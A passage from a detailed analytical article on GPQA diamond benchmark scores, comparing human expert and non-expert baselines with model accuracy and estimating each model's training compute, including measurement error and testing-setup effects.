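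The 65% expert accuracy is the right comparison for scores on the extended set. It is probably too low for the diamond set, because removing faulty questions should make the exam easier for a competent specialist. The difference from 69.7% is small, though, so using 65% by mistake would distort a chart far less than using 81%.

The 74% expert agreement rate is best left off the chart because it gives experts credit for some of their mistakes, and model scores include no such credit. The rate is still useful for checking the quality of the extended set's answer key.

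There is no comparable choice for the non-expert line, because no published study appears to have tested a new group of outsiders on the diamond set. OpenAI recruited only people with PhDs and reported no separate score for people working outside their fields. The 34% from the extended set therefore has to stand in. It is probably too high, because the diamond set favours questions that outsiders find difficult. The extreme example above suggests that the true figure could be as low as 28%. Removing faulty questions may raise the true figure slightly, since an outsider who gets the right answer loses the point if the answer key is wrong.

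The unconfirmed 22% would be a worse choice. It is below the chance level, and even the lowest of the 138 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard scores 27%. Pairing it with the experts' 81% would widen the vertical distance between the lines from about 36 points to 59. Although both figures would come from the same people answering the same questions, much of the increase would come from how GPQA selected those questions, because the filter pushes the two figures in opposite directions.

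Researchers could get a better non-expert figure without much difficulty. They could recruit scientists from other fields, give them the diamond questions with web access but no chatbots, and block or monitor access to the published answers. At the original rate of three non-experts per question and 35 minutes per attempt, this would take about 350 hours and cost roughly $35,000 at $100 an hour.

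## Getting a comparable score and a compute estimate for each model

For each model on the chart, accuracy is easier to establish than training compute. Anyone with access to the model can measure its accuracy on the diamond set, though two careful testers may get different results. Outsiders usually have to estimate the training compute, because only the developer knows the exact figure.

### Prompt, temperature and tools

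GPQA came with code for testing models, but most testers now use their own version. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four of these versions. Each sends the model a question, four options and some instructions. They differ in the wording, the system message and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures to see how much these choices affect its score. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the experiment couldn't show that any setting was better. Prompts had a larger effect on older models.

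Prompt wording can affect a model's accuracy on single questions far more than its total score. *Prompting Science Report 1* tested GPT-4o on every diamond question 100 times under each of several prompts. Switching between "please" and "I order you" changed the model's success rate on some questions by about 60 percentage points. The changes went in both directions, and the total score showed no clear difference.

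Tools are a bigger problem because GPQA's questions and answers are public, and a model with web search might find them. Scores obtained with search therefore don't belong on the same chart as scores obtained without it.

### One answer or many

Most testers report the average accuracy of single attempts. Taking the most common of many answers instead raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points, and the gain can be larger. In Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 59.4% with single answers and 67.2% with a majority vote over 32, which puts it above the 65% expert level. Claude 3 Opus gains nine points in the same way. Anthropic also gave the models five worked examples in the voting condition, so voting may not account for the whole gain.

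A stricter standard lowers the score. With the usual formatting instruction, GPT-4o answered about 47% of the diamond questions correctly in at least 51 of 100 attempts, about 36% in at least 90, and about 30% in all 100. The same answers can therefore put GPT-4o well above the non-expert line or below it, depending on the standard. They varied this much even though *Prompting Science Report 1* used a temperature of 0, which should make a model's answers nearly repeatable.

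Each person behind the human lines answered a given question once. The average over single attempts is the closest equivalent for a model.

### Answers the grader cannot read

A program marks the answers by searching the model's output for a set phrase, which for Epoch AI is "Answer:" followed by a letter.

A wrong answer format can lower a model's score far more than it lowered Yi-34B-Chat's. Its successor, Yi-1.5-34B, scored 6% in Epoch AI's 2024 results. If its readable answers were correct no more often than guesses, only about a quarter of its answers were readable. Llama 3-8B scored 30% with almost exactly the same training compute, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Formatting probably explains much of the 24-point difference.

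These failures are most common among the smaller, older models, so they pull down the left end of the chart and make the rise in accuracy look steeper than it is. An analyst fitting a curve would do better to leave out any model that scores well below 25%.

Newer models may have similar trouble. Vals AI lists Laguna M.1 at 27% and Laguna XS.2, presumably a smaller model from the same family, at 55%. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 35%, nine points below Mistral Small 3.1. Laguna M.1 and Mistral Medium 3.5 both took over four minutes to respond, so they may have reached their output limit before answering, or answered in a format the program didn't detect.

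The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models, whose weights anyone can download, through different hosting companies, and each model's GPQA score varied between hosts. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Others allowed shorter answers than they advertised, and the largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to take the test properly. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment, but it normally resolves them before publishing a score.

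Open models tend to have the best compute estimates, so many of the chart's points with a reliable horizontal position come from models that testers accessed through an outside host.

### How much of a score is luck

Even a perfectly run test has only 198 questions, and a different 198 of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, each answered once, it is

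√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

At 70% accuracy on the diamond set, the standard error is 3.3 points, the same as for OpenAI's PhD holders. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 6 points, either way. The standard error is almost the same at 34% accuracy.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that averaging over repeated runs reduces the part of this error that comes from the model's inconsistency, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In his example, the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and *K* runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of its single-run value.

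| Runs | Standard error on 198 questions, at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points |
| 4 (the default in Inspect Evals) | 2.5 points |
| 16 (Epoch AI's usual number) | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2.1 points |

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average.

A claim about graduate-level science questions in general has to include the full error, including the second part. The second part doesn't matter if the claim is only about how well a model does on these 198 questions, which sixteen runs measure precisely.

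When two models take the same test, both scores depend on the same selection of questions. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question, which gives a smaller error than comparing their totals. Small leads may still be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

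At Epoch AI's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 6.4-point error in a score corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in compute. A crossing point that depends on a single run of one model is uncertain by at least that much, even if the model's training compute is known exactly.

### Four scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has at least four published scores on the diamond set:

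| Tester | Score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65.0% | Single answers, no worked examples |
| Vals AI | 59.3% ± 2.5 | Apparently two passes through the set |
| Epoch AI, 2024 results | 58% | Step-by-step prompt, temperature 1 |
| Epoch AI, later figure | 55% ± 3 | 16 runs |

The first score, 65.0%, comes from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* and equals the expert level. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives that percentage, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs, though it doesn't say how many.

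Vals AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest* gives the second. Its score of 59.34% matches 235 correct answers out of 396, and its stated error matches the formula above for 396 independent answers. But two answers to the same question aren't independent, so the true error is probably closer to three points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch AI's later one. Both scores come from the same questions, so they could differ by chance only if the model's answers varied between runs. Epoch AI's 2024 results list a standard deviation of 2.3 points for this model, apparently between runs. A single run ten points above the average would be extremely unusual, and an average of several runs that far above it would be even more unusual.

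If the settings are the cause, as Epoch AI believes, the system prompt is one possible explanation. OpenAI's testing code supplies a long system prompt for two other Claude models, while Epoch AI leaves it empty. Nobody has confirmed this, and it wouldn't explain why Epoch AI's own two figures differ by three points.

Both independent testers put the model below the 65% expert level, and it falls short of the 69.7% recruited-expert level in all four cases. The disagreement therefore affects claims about when models first reached the 65% level, but not the 69.7% level, which best suits the diamond set.

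### Self-reported and independent scores

Epoch AI tested whether developers routinely inflate their scores, as a ten-point gap might suggest. It took the best model it had run from each of eight developers and compared the published diamond score with its own. Mistral had published no score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
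|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by its standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been significant at the 5% level. None came close, and the largest was 1.0. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

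That conclusion is sound for large exaggerations, but the test couldn't have detected ones smaller than about four to six points. The test is also too lenient, because most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions, which was the same for both scores.

The October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed, with a result of about 3.3. It wasn't in the sample because Epoch AI used only one model per developer, and Anthropic's was the later Opus 4.1.

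For older models, published scores tend to be slightly higher than Epoch AI's. Anthropic's addendum lists scores for ten models that Epoch AI also tested in 2024, including models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Seven of these scores are at least a point above Epoch AI's, and the other three are within a point. The average difference is about two points, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute.

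For the chart, using one tester for every model matters more than finding each model's best score. If a tester's settings lower every model's score by three points, both crossing points move to higher compute by about the same factor, so the distance between them hardly changes. Mixing published scores for some models with independent scores for others could change that distance, because the settings may differ between models.

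### Estimating compute by counting operations

The simplest estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. The forward pass, in which the model processes a token, uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

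A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks, so only the parameters used for each token count towards its compute. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token. With 10.2 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would make the estimate 11 times too high.

### Estimating compute from chips and time

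The second method starts from the hardware:

chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Few developers publish their utilisation, and in one analysis Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models.

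Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, has enough public information for both methods. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meta also reported 6.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. Meta's larger 405B model achieved a utilisation of 38–41%, and Epoch AI assumed 43% for the 70B model because a smaller model needs less communication between machines:

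(6.4 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.43 = 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is the midpoint on a logarithmic axis, and got 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware-based estimate is 56% higher than the one from counting operations. The two would agree if utilisation were about 28%. Utilisation may have been that low, or Meta's chip-hours may include work outside the main training run. Epoch AI says in its guide that it prefers counting operations when the information allows, which would favour the estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

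Because of this choice, Epoch AI's 2024 results list Hermes 2 Theta, which Nous Research built on Llama 3-70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, which is oddly less than the figure for Llama 3-70B itself. The discrepancy is only about a tenth of an order of magnitude, too small to matter much on the chart.

The methods agree better for other models:

| Model | Counting operations | Chips and time | Difference |
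|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Llama 3-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 56% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 4% |

Nvidia didn't report how long Nemotron-4 took to train, so Epoch AI estimated it from the speed of the main stage of training, which processed 9.4 million tokens every eight seconds. At that pace, nine trillion tokens would take 89 days.

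### When developers disclose little

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count or training data. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range.

Even this range may be too narrow. Epoch AI grades its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning there should be a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the training time and hardware come from second-hand reports. A factor of 31 either way would widen the range to between about 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the whole width of the chart.

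Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral AI's first Mistral Large model, from February 2024, using a press report that training cost less than €20 million and a commentator's guess that renting a chip cost €1.90 an hour. These figures give about 10.5 million chip-hours, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 30%. The estimate would halve if the rental price were twice as high, and rise by two-thirds if utilisation were 50%.

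For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Epoch AI based its compute estimate on a speculative parameter count and considers the estimate accurate to within a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-4 scored 33%, Mistral Large 34% and GLM-4 36%, so three of the least certain compute estimates are for models that scored very close to non-expert accuracy.

Many other models have no estimate at all. Epoch AI's 2024 results leave training compute blank for:

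- every Claude model from Anthropic;
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview;
- Google's Gemini models, although Google gives enough detail about its open Gemma models for an estimate;
- several Mistral models, including some with public weights.

Compute estimates are missing most often for the highest-scoring models. All five models that scored above 51% in those results lack one, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

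Analysts can fill such gaps by working backwards from test scores. They fit a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then use it to find the compute that would match the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI does this for some models but warns against using the results to study how scores depend on compute. On a GPQA chart, a model placed this way would lie near the curve because its compute was estimated from test scores.

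### What a compute estimate leaves out

Training compute normally covers only the final version of a model. It excludes earlier, smaller trial models and abandoned runs, which can also use a lot of computation. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pre-trained model the developer built on, but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

When a model learns from another model, the figure also omits the other model's training compute. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, a method called distillation. In Epoch AI's view, Flash's compute implicitly includes Pro's. A count based only on Flash's own parameters and tokens would place it too far to the left on the curve, because its score is partly a result of Pro's training.

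Numerical precision is another simplification. Chips can do arithmetic with more or fewer digits, and Epoch AI counts every operation equally whichever they use.

Omitting the same share of every model's compute would matter little, because it would scale every estimate by the same factor and leave the ratio between two crossing points unchanged. Distillation and reinforcement learning are harder to allow for, because they contributed much more to some models than to others.

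## Which models passed each human level, and at what training compute

Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, scored 35% on the diamond set. That is above the non-expert level of 34%, but on 198 questions a one-point lead could easily be luck. A safer rule counts a model as having passed a human level only when its score is above the line by more than one standard error. For a single run near any of the three lines, that error is 3.3 or 3.4 points, so a model needs about:

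- 37.4% to pass the non-expert level (34%);
- 68.4% to pass the expert level (65%);
- 73.0% to pass the recruited-expert level (69.7%).

Under this rule, a model whose true accuracy exactly equals a human level would still pass about one time in six, so a narrow pass is weak evidence that a model exceeds that level.

The first model to pass a human level is rarely the one that did so with the least training compute. The first is usually a large, expensive model whose developer keeps its training compute secret, while the model that used the least compute usually comes later, from a developer that has found a more efficient way to train. The lowest compute for each level can keep falling as new models appear, but the date of the first pass is fixed once the scores are settled.

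The table lists 14 models in order of release. The compute figures for the later DeepSeek models and for Kimi are calculations explained below.

| Model | Release | Diamond score | Measured by | Training compute (FLOP) | Lines passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | 33% | Epoch AI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43% | Epoch AI | Undisclosed | 34% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 34% | Epoch AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | None |
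| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 42% | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 34% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 35% | Epoch AI | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 51% | Epoch AI | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70% | Epoch AI | Undisclosed | 34%, 65% |
| o1 | Announced September 2024 | 77.3% | OpenAI | Undisclosed | 34%, 65%, 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 54.5% | Vals AI | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 34% |
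| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 71.7% | Epoch AI | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 34%, 65% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 74.2% | Vals AI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 34%, 65%, 69.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | February 2025 | 75.3% | Vals AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 34%, 65%, 69.7% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | July 2025 | 71.5% | Vals AI | About 3 × 10²⁴ | 34%, 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 84.1% | Vals AI | About 3–6 × 10²⁴ | 34%, 65%, 69.7% |

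### The non-expert level

Among the models in Epoch AI's 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo was the earliest to pass the non-expert level. It came out on 6 November 2023, the same month as GPQA, and scored 43%. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 35%, which is within the margin of error of the non-expert level.

DeepSeek-V2 passed the 34% non-expert level with the least compute, scoring 42%. It uses 21 billion parameters per token and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

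That score may belong to DeepSeek-V2.5, a September 2024 successor to DeepSeek-V2 with an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI accessed DeepSeek-V2 through DeepSeek's own service under the name "deepseek-chat", and Epoch AI's mathematics results use the same name for DeepSeek-V2.5. If DeepSeek had already switched the name to the newer model when Epoch AI ran GPQA, the pass belongs at DeepSeek-V2.5's compute. That would raise the crossing point by a factor of 1.8, which is small compared with the other differences at this line.

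Gemma 2 27B (an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP), Mistral Large (1.1 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) all scored within a point of 34%. GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 and scored nine points lower. The GPT-4 estimate would have to be very far off to account for that difference in compute, since even the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is eight times DeepSeek-V2's figure.

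GPT-4's age explains part of the gap. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that newer models outperform older ones trained with the same compute, and attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. But models of similar age also differ in how well they score for their compute. Gemma 2 27B came out a month after DeepSeek-V2, used twice the compute and scored seven points lower. DBRX, which the software company Databricks released in March 2024, used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 30%.

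No model in those results passed the 34% non-expert line with less than 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Gemma 2 9B came closest, scoring 32% with 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The true non-expert accuracy on the diamond set may well be lower than 34%. If it were 28%, the lowest plausible value, Gemma 2 9B would pass by four points, and the least compute used by any passing model would fall by more than half.

### GPT-4 as a borderline case

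GPT-4 has two scores, one on each side of the 34% non-expert level. The published score of 39%, which OpenAI cites, is five points above that level, and Epoch AI's score of 33% is one point below it.

The two figures may come from different sets of questions, because OpenAI doesn't say which GPQA set the 39% refers to. If it was the extended set, GPT-4 and the non-experts faced the same questions, and the standard error on about 546 questions would be 2.1 points, which makes the pass fairly convincing. If it was the diamond set, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the pass much less convincing.

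The prompts may also have differed. According to Vals AI, the GPQA paper tested models both with and without worked examples, and it is unconfirmed which method produced the 39%. Epoch AI gave no examples, and these can help an older model by showing it what a readable answer looks like. The GPT-4 versions may have differed too, since Epoch AI tested the 13 June 2023 version and the version behind the 39% is unconfirmed.

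Chance could just barely explain the whole gap. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 3.3 points for GPT-4, apparently between runs. A single run at 39% would be 1.8 standard deviations above Epoch AI's average, and about one run in 14 would be at least that far from the average in either direction.

The choice of human figure matters as much as the choice of model score. Against a non-expert line of 28%, even Epoch AI's 33% score for GPT-4 would pass. GPT-4 is best described as about level with scientists from other fields who had a search engine. If that counts as a pass, the earliest pass moves back from November 2023 to June 2023 or earlier, before GPQA existed. The lowest training compute that passes the line is the same either way, because GPT-4 was among the models trained with the most compute at the time.

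### The expert levels

Before September 2024, no model in Epoch AI's results reached 65%. The best score from a model without reasoning training was 58%. Even Anthropic's disputed 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would only have matched the human level.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass the expert level. It scored 70% in Epoch AI's test and 73.3% in OpenAI's. Both scores pass the expert level, but only the 73.3% passes the recruited-expert level, exceeding the rule's requirement by a third of a point. The smaller o1-mini scored 61% in Epoch AI's test and passed neither level.

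OpenAI announced o1 itself on the same day but released only the preview version. Three scores exist for o1:

- 77.3% in OpenAI's announcement, which used the maximum setting for test-time compute;
- 75.7% for the version dated 17 December 2024, in a comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name;
- 73.2% in Vals AI's test.

All three pass the recruited-expert level, although Vals AI's does so only by a fraction of a point.

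That conclusion treats the human figure as exact. If its standard error is also 3.3 points, the difference between 69.7% and o1's 77.3% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. o1's lead of 7.6 points is then 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. The real error is probably smaller because the people and the model answered the same questions. If OpenAI published o1's answers, a question-by-question comparison could show whether the lead is significant. Three months later, OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for o3, which is clearly above the human figure even after allowing for this error.

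OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of o1-preview or o1. Epoch AI gives no specific estimate for o1, but believes it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* states that o1's improvement over GPT-4o didn't come from a lot more training compute. The earliest passes at both expert levels therefore have well-established dates but can't be placed on the training-compute axis.

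### What o1's average hides

OpenAI broke its scores down by subject. The figures are averages for single answers:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Each subject's weight depends on its number of questions, which can be worked out from the same table. OpenAI also gives each model's score by majority vote over 64 answers. The vote on each question is either right or wrong, so each percentage must match a whole number of correct answers. A split of 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions adds up to 198 and reproduces all nine subject scores.

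With those weights, o1 passed the 69.7% level because of its physics score. If it had scored 69.7% in physics and its other two scores had stayed the same, its total would have been 67.3%. In chemistry, the largest subject, it scored just below 65%, the experts' overall average. The standard error on 93 questions is five points, so o1 may have been somewhat better or worse at chemistry than that average.

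The biology score is based on 19 questions and has a standard error of more than ten points, so it cannot establish whether o1 reached the level of a biologist. The biology scores also do not support a comparison of the three models, because the whole rise from GPT-4o to o1 is about one and a half questions.

The subject scores also suggest a mistake in OpenAI's table. The table lists majority-vote scores of 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1, which would put the weaker model ahead. Adding up the correct answers in each subject gives 147 for o1-preview (74.2%) and 155 for o1 (78.3%), so o1's total was probably entered in o1-preview's column. With the corrected figures, voting adds about a point for each model, far less than the 5.5 points it added for GPT-4o.

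### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has disclosed enough about its models to place a reasoning model on the compute axis. DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

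The reported chip-hours are consistent with the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each trillion tokens took 180,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 2.66 million hours for all the tokens. The H800 is about as fast as the H100, at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.66 million chip-hours means a utilisation of about 35%, well within the normal range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, so the utilisation would be nearer 17% if measured against that speed.

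DeepSeek reports 59.1% for V3, and Vals AI measured 54.5%. An updated version from March 2025 scored 61.6% in Vals AI's test. None of these scores reaches the expert level.

DeepSeek then trained the model to reason by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that this stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on roughly 2 trillion tokens of generated text, but with many uncertainties. Including V3's training, R1's total is about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 scored 71.7% in Epoch AI's test and 71.5% in DeepSeek's own.

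R1 passes the 65% level with less than a fifth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Its score is two points above the recruited-expert level, which is too close to count as a pass.

R1 scored above both the 65% and 69.7% human levels, but DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, states that human experts still did better on GPQA. The comparison must therefore rest on a higher human figure, presumably the original experts' inflated 81%. The paper also describes the experts as having access to web resources and suggests that R1 might close the gap with the same access. This second-hand description of how GPQA tested its experts is too brief to settle whether they did search the web.

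### Grok 3 and Kimi K2

xAI's Grok 3 is the most expensive model in the table. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Vals AI measured 74.2%, apparently without the model's reasoning mode. That passes all three lines. Grok 2, at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 50.8% in the same test.

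Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within three points of Grok 3 with a tiny fraction of the compute. Its successor, K2.5, kept its design of one trillion parameters with 32 billion used per token, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has evidently had updates since that date. The survey puts K2.5's pre-training data at about 15 trillion tokens. The number for K2 itself is unconfirmed, but with the same amount its compute would be

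6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The conclusion would hold even if the token count were wrong. Doubling the tokens would bring K2's training compute to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To match Grok 3's compute, Moonshot would have needed to train K2 on 2,400 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

K2 Instruct, the version without a long chain of thought, scored 71.5%, which passes the expert level but not the recruited-expert level. K2.5 scored 84.1%, which passes all three human levels, but its training compute is less certain than K2's. If Moonshot started training K2.5 from K2's parameters, which their shared design would allow, the 15 trillion tokens are in addition to K2's and the total is closer to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither compute estimate includes reinforcement learning.

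### GPT-4.5 and the problem of circular estimates

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is hard to place on the chart. It otherwise looks like an ideal test of what pre-training alone can do, since it was a very large model without reasoning training.

Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI appears to have estimated that figure from scores on several benchmarks, including GPQA, so using it here would be circular. The list's figures for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have the same problem, so the table above gives no compute for GPT-4 Turbo.

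Epoch AI tested the method for inferring training compute on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V2 has the lowest training compute of the models that passed the non-expert level, so using the inferred figure would have hidden most of its efficiency.

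Hardware offers a separate route. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the low ends of both ranges give

40,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Even the lower result is almost twice the figure inferred from benchmarks. There is weak support for it in a rule of thumb used by tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, that compute rises a hundredfold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. Half a step would be a factor of ten, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

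If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 needed far more training compute to reach its scores than the benchmark method predicts. The table omits GPT-4.5 because Vals AI has no entry for it, which leaves it without a comparable independent score.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is easier to place on the curve because its compute estimate doesn't depend on test scores. Anthropic's comments suggest that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model scored 67.4% without extended thinking, a point short of passing the expert level, and 75.3% with it.

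### The least compute at each line

DeepSeek-V2 still has the lowest well-documented training compute of any model that passed the non-expert level of 34%, at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It did so without a long chain of thought. A small reasoning model has very likely passed with less compute, but none has both a confirmed score and a confirmed compute figure.

Among models that passed the expert level without reasoning, Kimi K2 used the least training compute, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 passed at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and K2.5 passed at between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are too close together and too uncertain to rank.

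OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, narrowly passed with 68.9% in Vals AI's test and probably used less training compute than R1. OpenAI hasn't published the number of training tokens, but a 20-billion-parameter model that used every parameter for every token would need about 32 trillion tokens to reach R1's total. gpt-oss-20b uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it would need many more. The amount of compute used for its reinforcement learning is uncertain and could be a large share of the total.

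Smaller reasoning models may have passed too. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters. If it had trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1-405B, its pre-training would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that its reinforcement learning added only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is negligible. An earlier stage of its training used worked reasoning produced by OpenAI's o3-mini, and these figures exclude o3-mini's own compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking has 4 billion parameters and would need to train on over 160 trillion tokens to use as much compute as R1. Vals AI tested neither model, and their GPQA scores are unconfirmed. If the Qwen model reliably scored above 68.4%, it would almost certainly have the lowest training compute of any model known to have passed the expert level.

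Of the models with a compute estimate, K2.5 used the least training compute to pass the recruited-expert level with reasoning, and Grok 3 used the least to pass without it, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Grok 3 figure reflects which developers disclose their compute more than how much compute the level requires. Without reasoning, Kimi K2 came within 1.5 points of passing with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed with its thinking mode off, scoring 76.3%. If its training used about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, which is unconfirmed, it needed roughly a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

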